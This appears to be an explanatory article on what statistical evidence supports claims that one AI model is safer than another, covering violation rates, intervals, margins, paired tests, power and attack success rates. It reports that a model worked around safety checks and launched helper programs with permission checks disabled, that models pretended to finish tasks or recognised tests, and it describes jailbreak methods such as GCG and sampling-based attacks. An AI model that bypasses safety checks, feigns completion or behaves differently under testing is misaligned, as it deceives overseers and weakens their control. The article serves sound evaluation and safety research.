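# What evidence should be required before claiming that one AI model is safer than another

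## What does it mean to call one AI model safer than another?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous quantities of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The companies that build the leading models release new versions every few months, each with published test results and a comparison to the previous version or a competitor's model. Many of these comparisons concern ability, but others concern safety. For example, a company may say that its new model gives less help to criminals, deceives its users less often, or adds little danger beyond what people can already obtain elsewhere. A comparative safety claim is a public statement that one model is safer than, as safe as, or no riskier than another.

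Most of the evidence for claims that one model is safer than another is in system cards, the documents in which developers report test results for a model at release. A card can exceed 200 pages and cover topics from knowledge of weapons to flattery. Developers usually run most of the tests themselves, as Anthropic does for its Claude models.

### How a safety test produces a number

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical test. Testers write prompts that ask for something harmful, in this case across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the model answers them. A judge, either a person or (very often) another language model with written grading instructions, decides whether each answer helped with the harm. The violation rate is the share of answers judged harmful or against the rules. Anthropic instead reports the share judged harmless, which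 it calls the "harmless response rate". Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% when given no extra instructions, so its violation rate was 5.33%.

In more elaborate, multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, aim and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user through a whole conversation. In automated audits, an "auditor" model receives several hundred short descriptions of worrying situations and acts out each one with the model under test, inventing emails, files and search results as it goes. Another model then scores the transcript. When testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

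A model's measured violation rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Fable 5.1 did worse on harmful requests than the models before it, and most of its gap to Claude Opus 5, the release just before it, came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but described how to make an injection safer. The judge flagged such answers for their procedural detail, although many of them discouraged drug use, and Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. A doctor at a needle exchange might well have judged them acceptable. A violation rate of 5.33% therefore means that about one answer in nineteen broke this rubric on a set of prompts chosen to be difficult, which doesn't establish how many of those answers would have hurt somebody.

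Developers also test models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the violation rate on single harmful requests fell from 0.86% for the earlier Opus 4.1 to 0.22%, while the rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 0.13% to 0.23%. Whether Opus 4.5 should be called "safer" or "safer but slightly less useful" depends on how "safer" is defined, though both changes are small.

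### Better, no worse, or the same

In everyday language, saying that one model is safer than another can mean any of three claims, which need different evidence. Let *d* be the new model's violation rate minus that of the reference model, the model it is compared with. A negative *d* means the new model has the lower violation rate.

A superiority claim is that *d* is below zero. A non-inferiority claim is weaker. It is that *d* is below some margin *M*, the largest worsening that will still count as "no worse". The margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, since otherwise the developer can always choose one that the result satisfies. An equivalence claim is that the two models are about the same, meaning that *d* lies between −*M* and +*M*.

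A test can only estimate *d*. The estimate comes with a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, here at the 95% level. A claim of superiority requires the whole interval to be below zero, non-inferiority requires its upper end to be below *M*, and equivalence requires the whole interval to be between the two limits.

Anthropic ran 93 scripted multi-turn cases ten times each, across ten risk areas, and reported that Opus 4.5 performed "similar or better" than Opus 4.1 in all ten. On conversations about deadly weapons, Opus 4.5 failed 5% of the time (±4 points) and Opus 4.1 failed 22% (±8). If the ± figures are 95% intervals and the two sets of runs are independent, Opus 4.5's failure rate was about 17 points lower, with an interval from roughly 8 to 26 points lower, which is good evidence of superiority on this test. On tracking and surveillance,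 Opus 4.5 failed 4% of the time (±4) and Opus 4.1 failed 3% (±3), a difference that Anthropic correctly described as not statistically significant. But the same rough calculation gives an interval from about 4 points lower to 6 points higher, so the new model could be somewhat better, or its failure rate could be three times the old one. This result would support a claim of non-inferiority if an increase of ten points were acceptable, but it would be inconclusive if the limit were two points.

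Safety comparisons most often go wrong by treating "no significant difference" as evidence that two models are equally safe. The less testing a company does, the more likely it is to find no significant difference, even if one model is less safe. To show that any gap is small, the company has to set a margin, the largest gap it would count as small, and show that its results rule out a larger one.

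### What developers have claimed

The boldest recent claim came in November 2025, when Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "likely the best-aligned frontier model in the AI industry to date". ("Aligned" here means roughly that the model does what its developer and users legitimately want, without deception, hidden aims or willing help with misuse.) The wording is softer elsewhere in the system card, "we suspect, the best aligned frontier model by any developer", and firmer in the list of key findings, where the model's rate of misaligned behaviour "appeared to be lower than any other recent frontier model".

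Anthropic has real evidence for this. Its main audit covered about 1,800 investigations per model, with 95% intervals, but compared Claude models only with each other. To compare them with other developers' models, Anthropic ran 362 investigations on each model using Petri, its open-source auditing toolkit. Three models, each from a different company, scored every transcript, and the published figure is the average of their scores, also with 95% intervals. Including rival companies' models as judges is a sensible precaution against a judge that favours its own family. Opus 4.5 consistently scored best on the safety measures, and only two other Claude models came close.

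The tests don't fully match the claim that Opus 4.5 is safer than other companies' models. Anthropic tested a preview version of Opus 4.5, using a version of Petri that was still in development, and stated that it expected the final model to be similar. The preview also showed somewhat more evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, than other companies' models did. The comparison reported five measures, all from Petri, which Anthropic made. The evidence is decent for the narrower claim that Opus 4.5 scored best on Petri.

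 The published wording covers a good deal more than one toolkit, and the word "likely" has to make up the difference.

Through 2026, Anthropic mostly claimed that its new models were no worse than, or about the same as, earlier ones. In May, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that on tests of harmful requests, mental health, child safety and bias, the model "generally performs as well as, or better than, Opus 4.7". In June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described its performance on such tests as "comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6". Beside a chart of audit scores, the launch announcement for Claude Mythos 5 described its level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Anthropic also wrote that Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8". None of these statements comes with a margin, and the summaries for Opus 4.8 and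 Sonnet 5 also give no interval or sample size, so someone who reads only the summary cannot tell how much worse a model could be and still count as "comparable".

Two models can be called "comparable" even when the data allow for a large difference between them. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic described the model's overall performance on suicide and self-harm as comparable to that of Mythos 5. In the multi-turn version of that test, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of conversations (±14 points) and Mythos 5 in 54% (±14). If we treat those as independent 95% intervals, Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from about 14 points worse than Mythos 5 to about 26 points better. Few people would regard a 14-point drop in appropriate answers to suicidal users as no change. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the numbers, but they do not establish that the two models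 are alike.

The company also reports unfavorable comparisons. In the same card, it reports "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared to Opus 5", and in the summary for Opus 4.8, it says the model was "somewhat less robust" than its predecessor in several tests of autonomous work. These comparisons deserve the same questions about size and uncertainty as the favorable ones.

Comparisons of the most serious risks often rest more on judgement than on any single score. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the November card for the next version and concluded that such assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise moderately, and decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agreed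 that the risk from misalignment was still "low". He also agreed with the outcome on biological weapons, but wanted to know how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its protections for teenagers as "industry-leading" in October 2026. The phrase implies that they are better than the rest of the industry's, without specifying a rival product, a type of harm or a measure. It therefore contains no specific comparison that could be reported with a confidence interval or a sample size.

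### Safer in what form, against what, and for whom

A claim with good statistics can still mislead if it leaves out what the company tested. Fable 5.1 is the clearest example. Anthropic ran the same harmful requests in two settings: on the bare model, as outside programmers receive it through the company's API (the interface for building products with the model), and on claude.ai, the consumer website, where a system prompt gives the model standing safety instructions. Converted into violation rates, the results were as follows.

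| Model | Bare model | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (±0.73) | 0.47% (±0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (±0.16) | 1.46% (±0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (±0.15) | 0.80% (±0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (±0.21) | 0.46% (±0.07) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% (±0.20) | not available |

Fable 5.1 is less safe than Opus 5 as a bare model but safer on claude.ai, and both gaps are much larger than the uncertainty around them. A company could truthfully advertise either result. The card gives intervals for these figures but not the number of prompts. Neither result reflects the complete product, because Anthropic switched off some safeguards for the tests that it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

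Two products can differ only in those outer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos relaxes them for organisations that apply for access. A claim that Fable is safer than Mythos would therefore be about the filters and who can use each product, not about the model they share.

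The type of harm matters just as much. Opus 4.8 was better than its predecessor at refusing malicious requests but worse at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working. Anthropic found that this gap closed with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to pretend that it had finished a task, but more likely than recent ones to assert something false when instructed to by a system prompt. Reaching a single verdict from results like these requires deciding how many false assertions are as bad as one successful attack. The same problem arises within a single test when failures differ in severity. Anthropic pointed out that the grading for Opus 4.5's multi-turn conversations did not distinguish mild failures from grave ones. A model could halve its violation rate and still do more damage if its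 remaining failures were severe enough.

A model's safety also depends on who uses it. Claude.ai is for adults only, and a violation rate measured with its system prompt may not apply to an app for schoolchildren that another company builds on the model without that prompt. Wider access can also create risks that no test of the model's answers will detect. Opus 4.8 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but it was made generally available. Anthropic therefore had to consider additional routes to harm, including that the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments.

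### Safer per answer, riskier in total

Two reasonable readings of "safer" can give opposite answers about the same model, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic presented it in April 2026 as its most capable model, with a large jump in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, as quoted in *Section 4a*, a published summary of its alignment chapter, describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, "by a significant margin". It also states that the model probably carries "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any the company had released up to then.

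These statements are compatible because they use different units. The first concerns how often the model misbehaves when it acts. The second concerns the harm that might follow in the world, which depends on at least two more things. As a simple approximation,

total expected harm = number of actions × rate of harmful actions × average harm of each.

Suppose an old model performs a million tasks a day and does something harmful in one out of 10,000, or 100 times a day. A new model halves that rate, but because it is more capable, people give it three million tasks a day, including more important ones, so each harmful action does twice the damage. It takes 150 harmful actions a day, which do as much damage as 300 of the old model's. The new model is half as likely to do something harmful on each task, but the total harm has tripled. To keep total harm the same, it would have needed to cut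 the rate to a sixth of the old model's.

Capability raises both of the other factors. A stronger model can work longer without supervision, gets access to more valuable systems, and has more ways around an obstacle. Even a low rate of incidents can add up at scale. Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or launching helper programs with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and served no separate goal. Still, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly a thousand incidents in ten million completions.

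Later cards show the same divergence. Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the rating changed for a different reason. The model did better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So a developer may raise its estimate of total risk, even as test scores improve, because it has learned that it understood its models less well than it thought.

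The rate per answer still matters. A customer choosing between two assistants for the same job, with the same workload and permissions, can choose the one with the lower rate because the other factors are roughly constant. A government worried about catastrophe cannot treat those factors as constant, because the better model will attract more use and more trust.

### No riskier than what is already available

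A developer can also argue that a model that might be dangerous in absolute terms still adds little danger, because people who want to do harm already have something equally capable. The relevant measure is then the harm with the release minus the harm without it, usually called marginal risk.

OpenAI made this argument in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and train further. An ordinary violation rate has limited value for such models because a determined user can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and, with access to web browsing, at biology tasks relevant to creating a threat. The result was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model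 that the company had already placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. They concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier".

The design has two strengths. It tests the model in the form a malicious user would actually have, and OpenAI's model card compared the specially trained gpt-oss largely with existing open models in their ordinary state, which if anything makes gpt-oss look worse. But the conclusion is a non-inferiority claim about risk, and it uses two adverbs instead of a margin. Without a number for "substantially", a reader cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

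Two models with equal capability scores can also differ in risk, because one may be more useful to an attacker. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek's R1, a leading open model of the time with 671 billion parameters, normally needs a server with several chips. If expensive hardware was keeping some people from using the stronger open models, a model of similar ability that is cheaper to run could add risk without advancing the frontier. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could do more than existing models, but capability scores don't measure how many more people could use that ability.

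## How many tests does it take to show a difference?

Suppose a developer gives two models the same 2,000 harmful requests. The reference model gives a harmful answer to 40 (a violation rate of 2.0%) and the new model to 30 (1.5%). The new model has a quarter fewer failures, but some or all of that gap could be due to chance. A different set of requests might have given a different result, and so might a second run on the same requests, because both models generate their answers partly at random.

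*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the approach to this problem that much later work builds on. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar prompts, and asks how much the score would change if the developer drew a new sample.

### Two separate samples

The simplest analysis uses only the totals. Let *p*₁ be the reference model's violation rate, *p*₂ the new model's, and *n* the number of prompts each model answered. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is

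SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

and the 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example the standard error is 0.41 percentage points, so the interval is −0.5 ± 0.81, or about −1.31 to +0.31. The new model could be 1.3 points better than the old one or 0.3 points worse. Because the interval includes zero, this analysis doesn't show that the new model is safer.

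Anyone can do this calculation from two published scores and their standard errors. As Miller notes, it works even if each developer used a different random subset of the same test.

### Pairing by prompt

Here, though, both models answered the same prompts, and the totals throw that information away. Suppose the individual results were as follows.

| | New model fails | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
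| Reference model fails | 20 | 20 |
| Reference model passes | 10 | 1,950 |

A paired analysis scores each prompt by the difference between the two models: −1 if only the reference model failed, +1 if only the new model failed, and 0 otherwise. The average is still −0.5 points. If *b* is the number of prompts on which only the reference model failed, *c* the number on which only the new one did, and *d* the average difference, the standard error becomes

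SE = √[ ((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n* ]

which is 0.27 points. The interval shrinks to about −1.04 to +0.04, a third narrower with no extra testing. Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, so much of the luck in the choice of prompts affects both and cancels. If their failures were unrelated, it would gain almost nothing.

The result still falls just short, and it is fragile. All the evidence about which model is safer comes from the 30 prompts on which they disagreed. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten. If the judge had passed just one of the ten answers on which only the new model failed, the interval would run from −1.08 to −0.02 and exclude zero, so the developer could announce a safer model. But an exact coin-toss calculation on the same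 data would still give a 6% probability of a split at least that uneven, above the usual 5% cut-off. When results are this close, the choice of method can determine whether the developer can claim a safer model, so the developer has to choose the method before collecting the data.

Outsiders can't run a paired analysis from violation rates alone. They need the four counts in the table, which a developer could publish without revealing any prompts.

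### Prompts that resemble each other

So far we have counted each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But developers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of requests. Suppose the 2,000 prompts are 200 requests, each worded ten ways. If the new model does better than the old one on one wording of a request, it will probably do better on the other nine too, so the 2,000 prompts provide less evidence than 2,000 separate requests would.

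Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, here between the paired differences. The standard error grows by the square root of DEFF. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.3, DEFF is 3.7 and the interval widens to about −1.53 to +0.53. The 2,000 prompts are worth about 540 independent ones, and the developer has lost more precision than pairing gained.

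The 0.3 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated the correlation at 0.74 for maths problems that shared a template, but typically only 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software repository. In the maths test, Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that ignored the grouping did not widen to reflect this, so in the ten-template design a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. In Anthropic's data, Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

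Those figures describe single models on tests of ability. In a paired comparison, any difficulty that affects both models equally cancels, so the correlation between differences could be lower. A developer can find out from its own results. Miller's formula for paired, grouped data is

SE = (1/*n*) √[ Σ (sum of the deviations within each group)² ]

where a deviation is one prompt's difference minus the average difference. If deviations within a group point in random directions they mostly cancel, and if they point the same way the squares make them count heavily. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, apply the same idea to a wider range of performance measures and derive superiority and non-inferiority tests from it.

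This correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's ten-template design, intervals built by resampling whole templates still contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other data. On the coding test, public results from ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Developers with many earlier models already have this kind of data.

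### Asking the same question again

Running each prompt several times takes less work than writing new ones, and it also helps detect differences between models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the choice of questions. Across many tests of ability, the variation in answers was usually the larger source once the models were paired, meaning compared question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the analyst treats them as separate samples. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

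However, running the same prompts again doesn't remove the luck in which prompts were chosen, and ten answers to one prompt are not ten independent tests. For example, Opus 4.5's failure rate of 4% (±4 points) on tracking and surveillance came from about nine scripts, each run ten times. The ±4 is roughly what the ordinary formula gives for 90 independent conversations, so it may understate how much the result would change with new scripts.

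*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy across the broader set of similar questions. Estimates of the second kind need wider uncertainty intervals, and NIST found that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the broader set. A claim that one model is safer is nearly always about requests that nobody has tested yet, so it needs the wider interval.

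### Planning a large enough test

A developer can work out before testing how many prompts it will need. The calculation uses statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it really exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the number of prompts is

*n* = 7.85 × *V* / δ²

where δ is the true difference between the models and *V* is the variance of the difference on one prompt. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the false-alarm rate with the power.) For separate samples, *V* is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). For a paired test it is (*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*², estimated from earlier results, and grouped prompts multiply it by DEFF.

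| Analysis of 2.0% against 1.5% | Interval from 2,000 prompts (points) | Prompts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | −1.31 to +0.31 | about 10,800 |
| Paired by prompt | −1.04 to +0.04 | about 4,700 |
| Paired, ten paraphrases per request | −1.53 to +0.53 | about 17,400 |

With 2,000 independent prompts, the paired test had only about a 45% chance of detecting a true half-point improvement. The developer in the example may well have built a safer model and simply run too small a test to show it. (A non-inferiority test needs a similar calculation, with the margin taking the place of δ.)

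Larger improvements are easier to detect, but even a large one takes many prompts if the harm is rare. To detect a drop in the violation rate from 2% to 1%, using a separate sample of prompts for each model, a developer needs about 2,300 prompts per model. To detect a drop from 0.1% to 0.05%, it needs about 47,000. In both cases, the developer should expect just under 50 failures from the old model and about half as many from the new one, so the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. As models improve, failures become rarer, and comparing the models takes more prompts.

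### What no failures can show

Sometimes a model doesn't fail at all. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

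Zero failures in 2,000 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.15%, or one in about 670. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 1,500 harmful answers. Two models can also both score perfectly without being equally safe. If one model's true failure rate were 0.1% and the other's 0.01%, there would be an 11% chance that neither failed on any of the 2,000 prompts.

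When a test finds no failures, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulations to show that the formula is also unreliable on other small tests. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works near zero. For no failures in 2,000, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.19%. This partly conflicts with Miller, who recommends the ordinary formula but assumes a large number of questions. The alternatives take a line or two of code and do no worse on large tests, so there is little reason not to use them.

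### Kaur's limit on what a clean result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses about a model: its harm rate is some worrying number *p*, or it is a lower, acceptable number *rp*. Kaur mostly sets *r* at 0.5, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean result on *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

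Λ = [ (1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*) ]ⁿ

The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift those odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is no failures on the longest list the budget allows, so that result sets the ceiling.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean result on it is strong evidence against the worrying hypothesis, because Λ is 0.07 and someone who began at 50:50 should lower their probability for that hypothesis to about 7%. For a rarer harm, with a worrying rate of 0.1%, the same result is nearly worthless, because Λ is 0.77 and the probability should only fall from 50% to about 44%.

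Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts needed to cut the odds to a fraction τ of what they were:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*) ] ≈ −ln τ / [ *p*(1 − *r*) ]

| Clean result cuts the odds of the worrying rate | If that rate is 1% | If 0.1% | If 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

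Kaur argues that the right row depends on how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs the hundredfold row. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, then for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect score can't halve the odds. Kaur argues that for such harms people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

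Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a worrying failure rate above about 0.13%, a clean result carries more information than a single failure. If the worrying rate is 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is itself reassuring. If it is 0.1%, a single failure counts against the model and carries more information than a clean result.

Kaur also calculated how well eight existing test suites could detect a halving of the harm rate from 1%. None reached 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100), with HarmBench (400) at 18.7% and AdvBench at 22.6%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,700 with a two-sided one. Showing that a single model's harm rate is probably below 1% takes less than a tenth as many. A model with a true rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of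 producing no harmful responses to 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

The audit's figures are less precise than they look, because Kaur took only the size of each suite from the suite itself and assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check for over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so the suites at both ends of the range don't test for harmful answers. Kaur also treats the two models' results as separate samples. A developer that paired the results by prompt would detect smaller differences than these figures imply, possibly much smaller.

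The ceiling itself depends on several further assumptions:

- The prompts are independent. Clustering makes a clean result more likely at any given harm rate, so it weakens the evidence.
- The judge's rule stays fixed. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers raises the measured rate, and can bring a rare harm within reach of a feasible test.
- The prompts represent real use. A clean result on one kind of prompt sets no limit on failures with another kind. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled a sample of real users' queries, although those queries were mostly ordinary ones and say little about real attackers.
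- The model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

The result also assumes that testers work through a fixed list of prompts. A skilled attacker who adapts to each answer can learn far more per attempt. In Kaur's illustration, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% rate, if the campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it would break 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. To use this argument, a developer has to try its attack on a model it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

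### Finding rare answers without millions of samples

Sampling many answers to each request can partly solve the problem of detecting rare harms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, four of the five gave harmful answers to under 2% of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to every request, over three million per model, those four gave at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of requests.

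The order of the models also changed with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. The first ranking may be the relevant one for a user who asks once, but the second is the relevant one for someone who can retry a request many times.

Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more willing to answer harmful requests, collected answers from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They then estimated the original model's harm rate by averaging the weights across all answers, counting harmless ones as zero. With 500 samples, the method can estimate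 rates of around one in 10,000, and overall it matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This weakens Kaur's limit but doesn't remove it. The method finds rare answers only to requests the tester already has, so it can't find a rare request that nobody thought to include. It also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of closed models seldom have. Developers do have that access, so they can't claim that rare failures on known requests are impractical to measure.

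### Current guidance on error bars

Miller's 2024 recommendations still cover most of what a reader needs: the number of questions, the number of groups, the standard error and, for comparisons, the paired difference with its own interval. Anthropic has adopted some of this, but the Fable 5.1 card doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can only estimate it from the intervals. By the usual formula, the ±0.73 points for the bare model would correspond to about 3,600 independent answers, and the ±0.16 for Opus 5 to about 53,000. Readers can't tell whether the tests differed that much in size or Anthropic calculated the intervals differently.

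Official bodies have since issued guidance on this. In January 2026 NIST published a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per question, and use power analysis where possible to choose the number of questions.

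However, the Network's document mainly concerns tests of capability. It expressly excludes both adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. Most claims that one model is safer than another rest on these excluded tests. The same statistics apply to them with little change, but a developer that publishes only a violation rate isn't departing from the guidance, which doesn't cover such tests.

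Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the documents reported the strength of the correlation between related prompts. Even with exact counts, readers may be unable to calculate how often users get harmful answers. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce one. But the company sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per answer.

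## When do two scores measure the same thing?

A bigger test reduces the error that comes from chance, but it doesn't help when two scores measure different things. A narrow confidence interval then makes a meaningless gap look reliable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates have this problem. The paper uses tools from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as democracy or intelligence.

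### What a score estimates

In an imaginary medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. These percentages matter mainly as estimates of survival among future patients. The exact quantity a result is meant to estimate is called the estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the estimands would differ, and adding more patients would not make the comparison valid.

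For an attack success rate, the estimand depends on what Chouldechova and colleagues call a threat model. It has three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles what answers really count as harmful
- a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful things attackers want and how often they want each
- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints.

A real test uses a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals.

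Comparing two scores is meaningful if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two estimands (the quantities the scores are meant to measure) would be good evidence for the claim. The second is measurement validity, which means that each score accurately measures its estimand. A precise definition isn't enough for either. A tester could define a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such answers perfectly, without learning anything about safety.

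This criticism applies only when people compare rates. A tester who finds one working attack has proved that it exists, even if the threat model is vague.

### One attempt against many

In most published studies, an attack success rate is the share of goals reached, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. Each study has its own rule for when a goal counts as reached.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The Huang group's method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, a method that adds a computed string of characters to each request. But GCG was given one answer per request, while the Huang group collected eight answers under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring program to pick the one most likely to count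 as harmful. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Because the methods had such different numbers of tries, the two success rates don't show which is more effective.

The Microsoft team then tested how much the settings mattered by putting the same 100 requests to two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per request under each of the 49 settings. About 20% of individual answers were harmful under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

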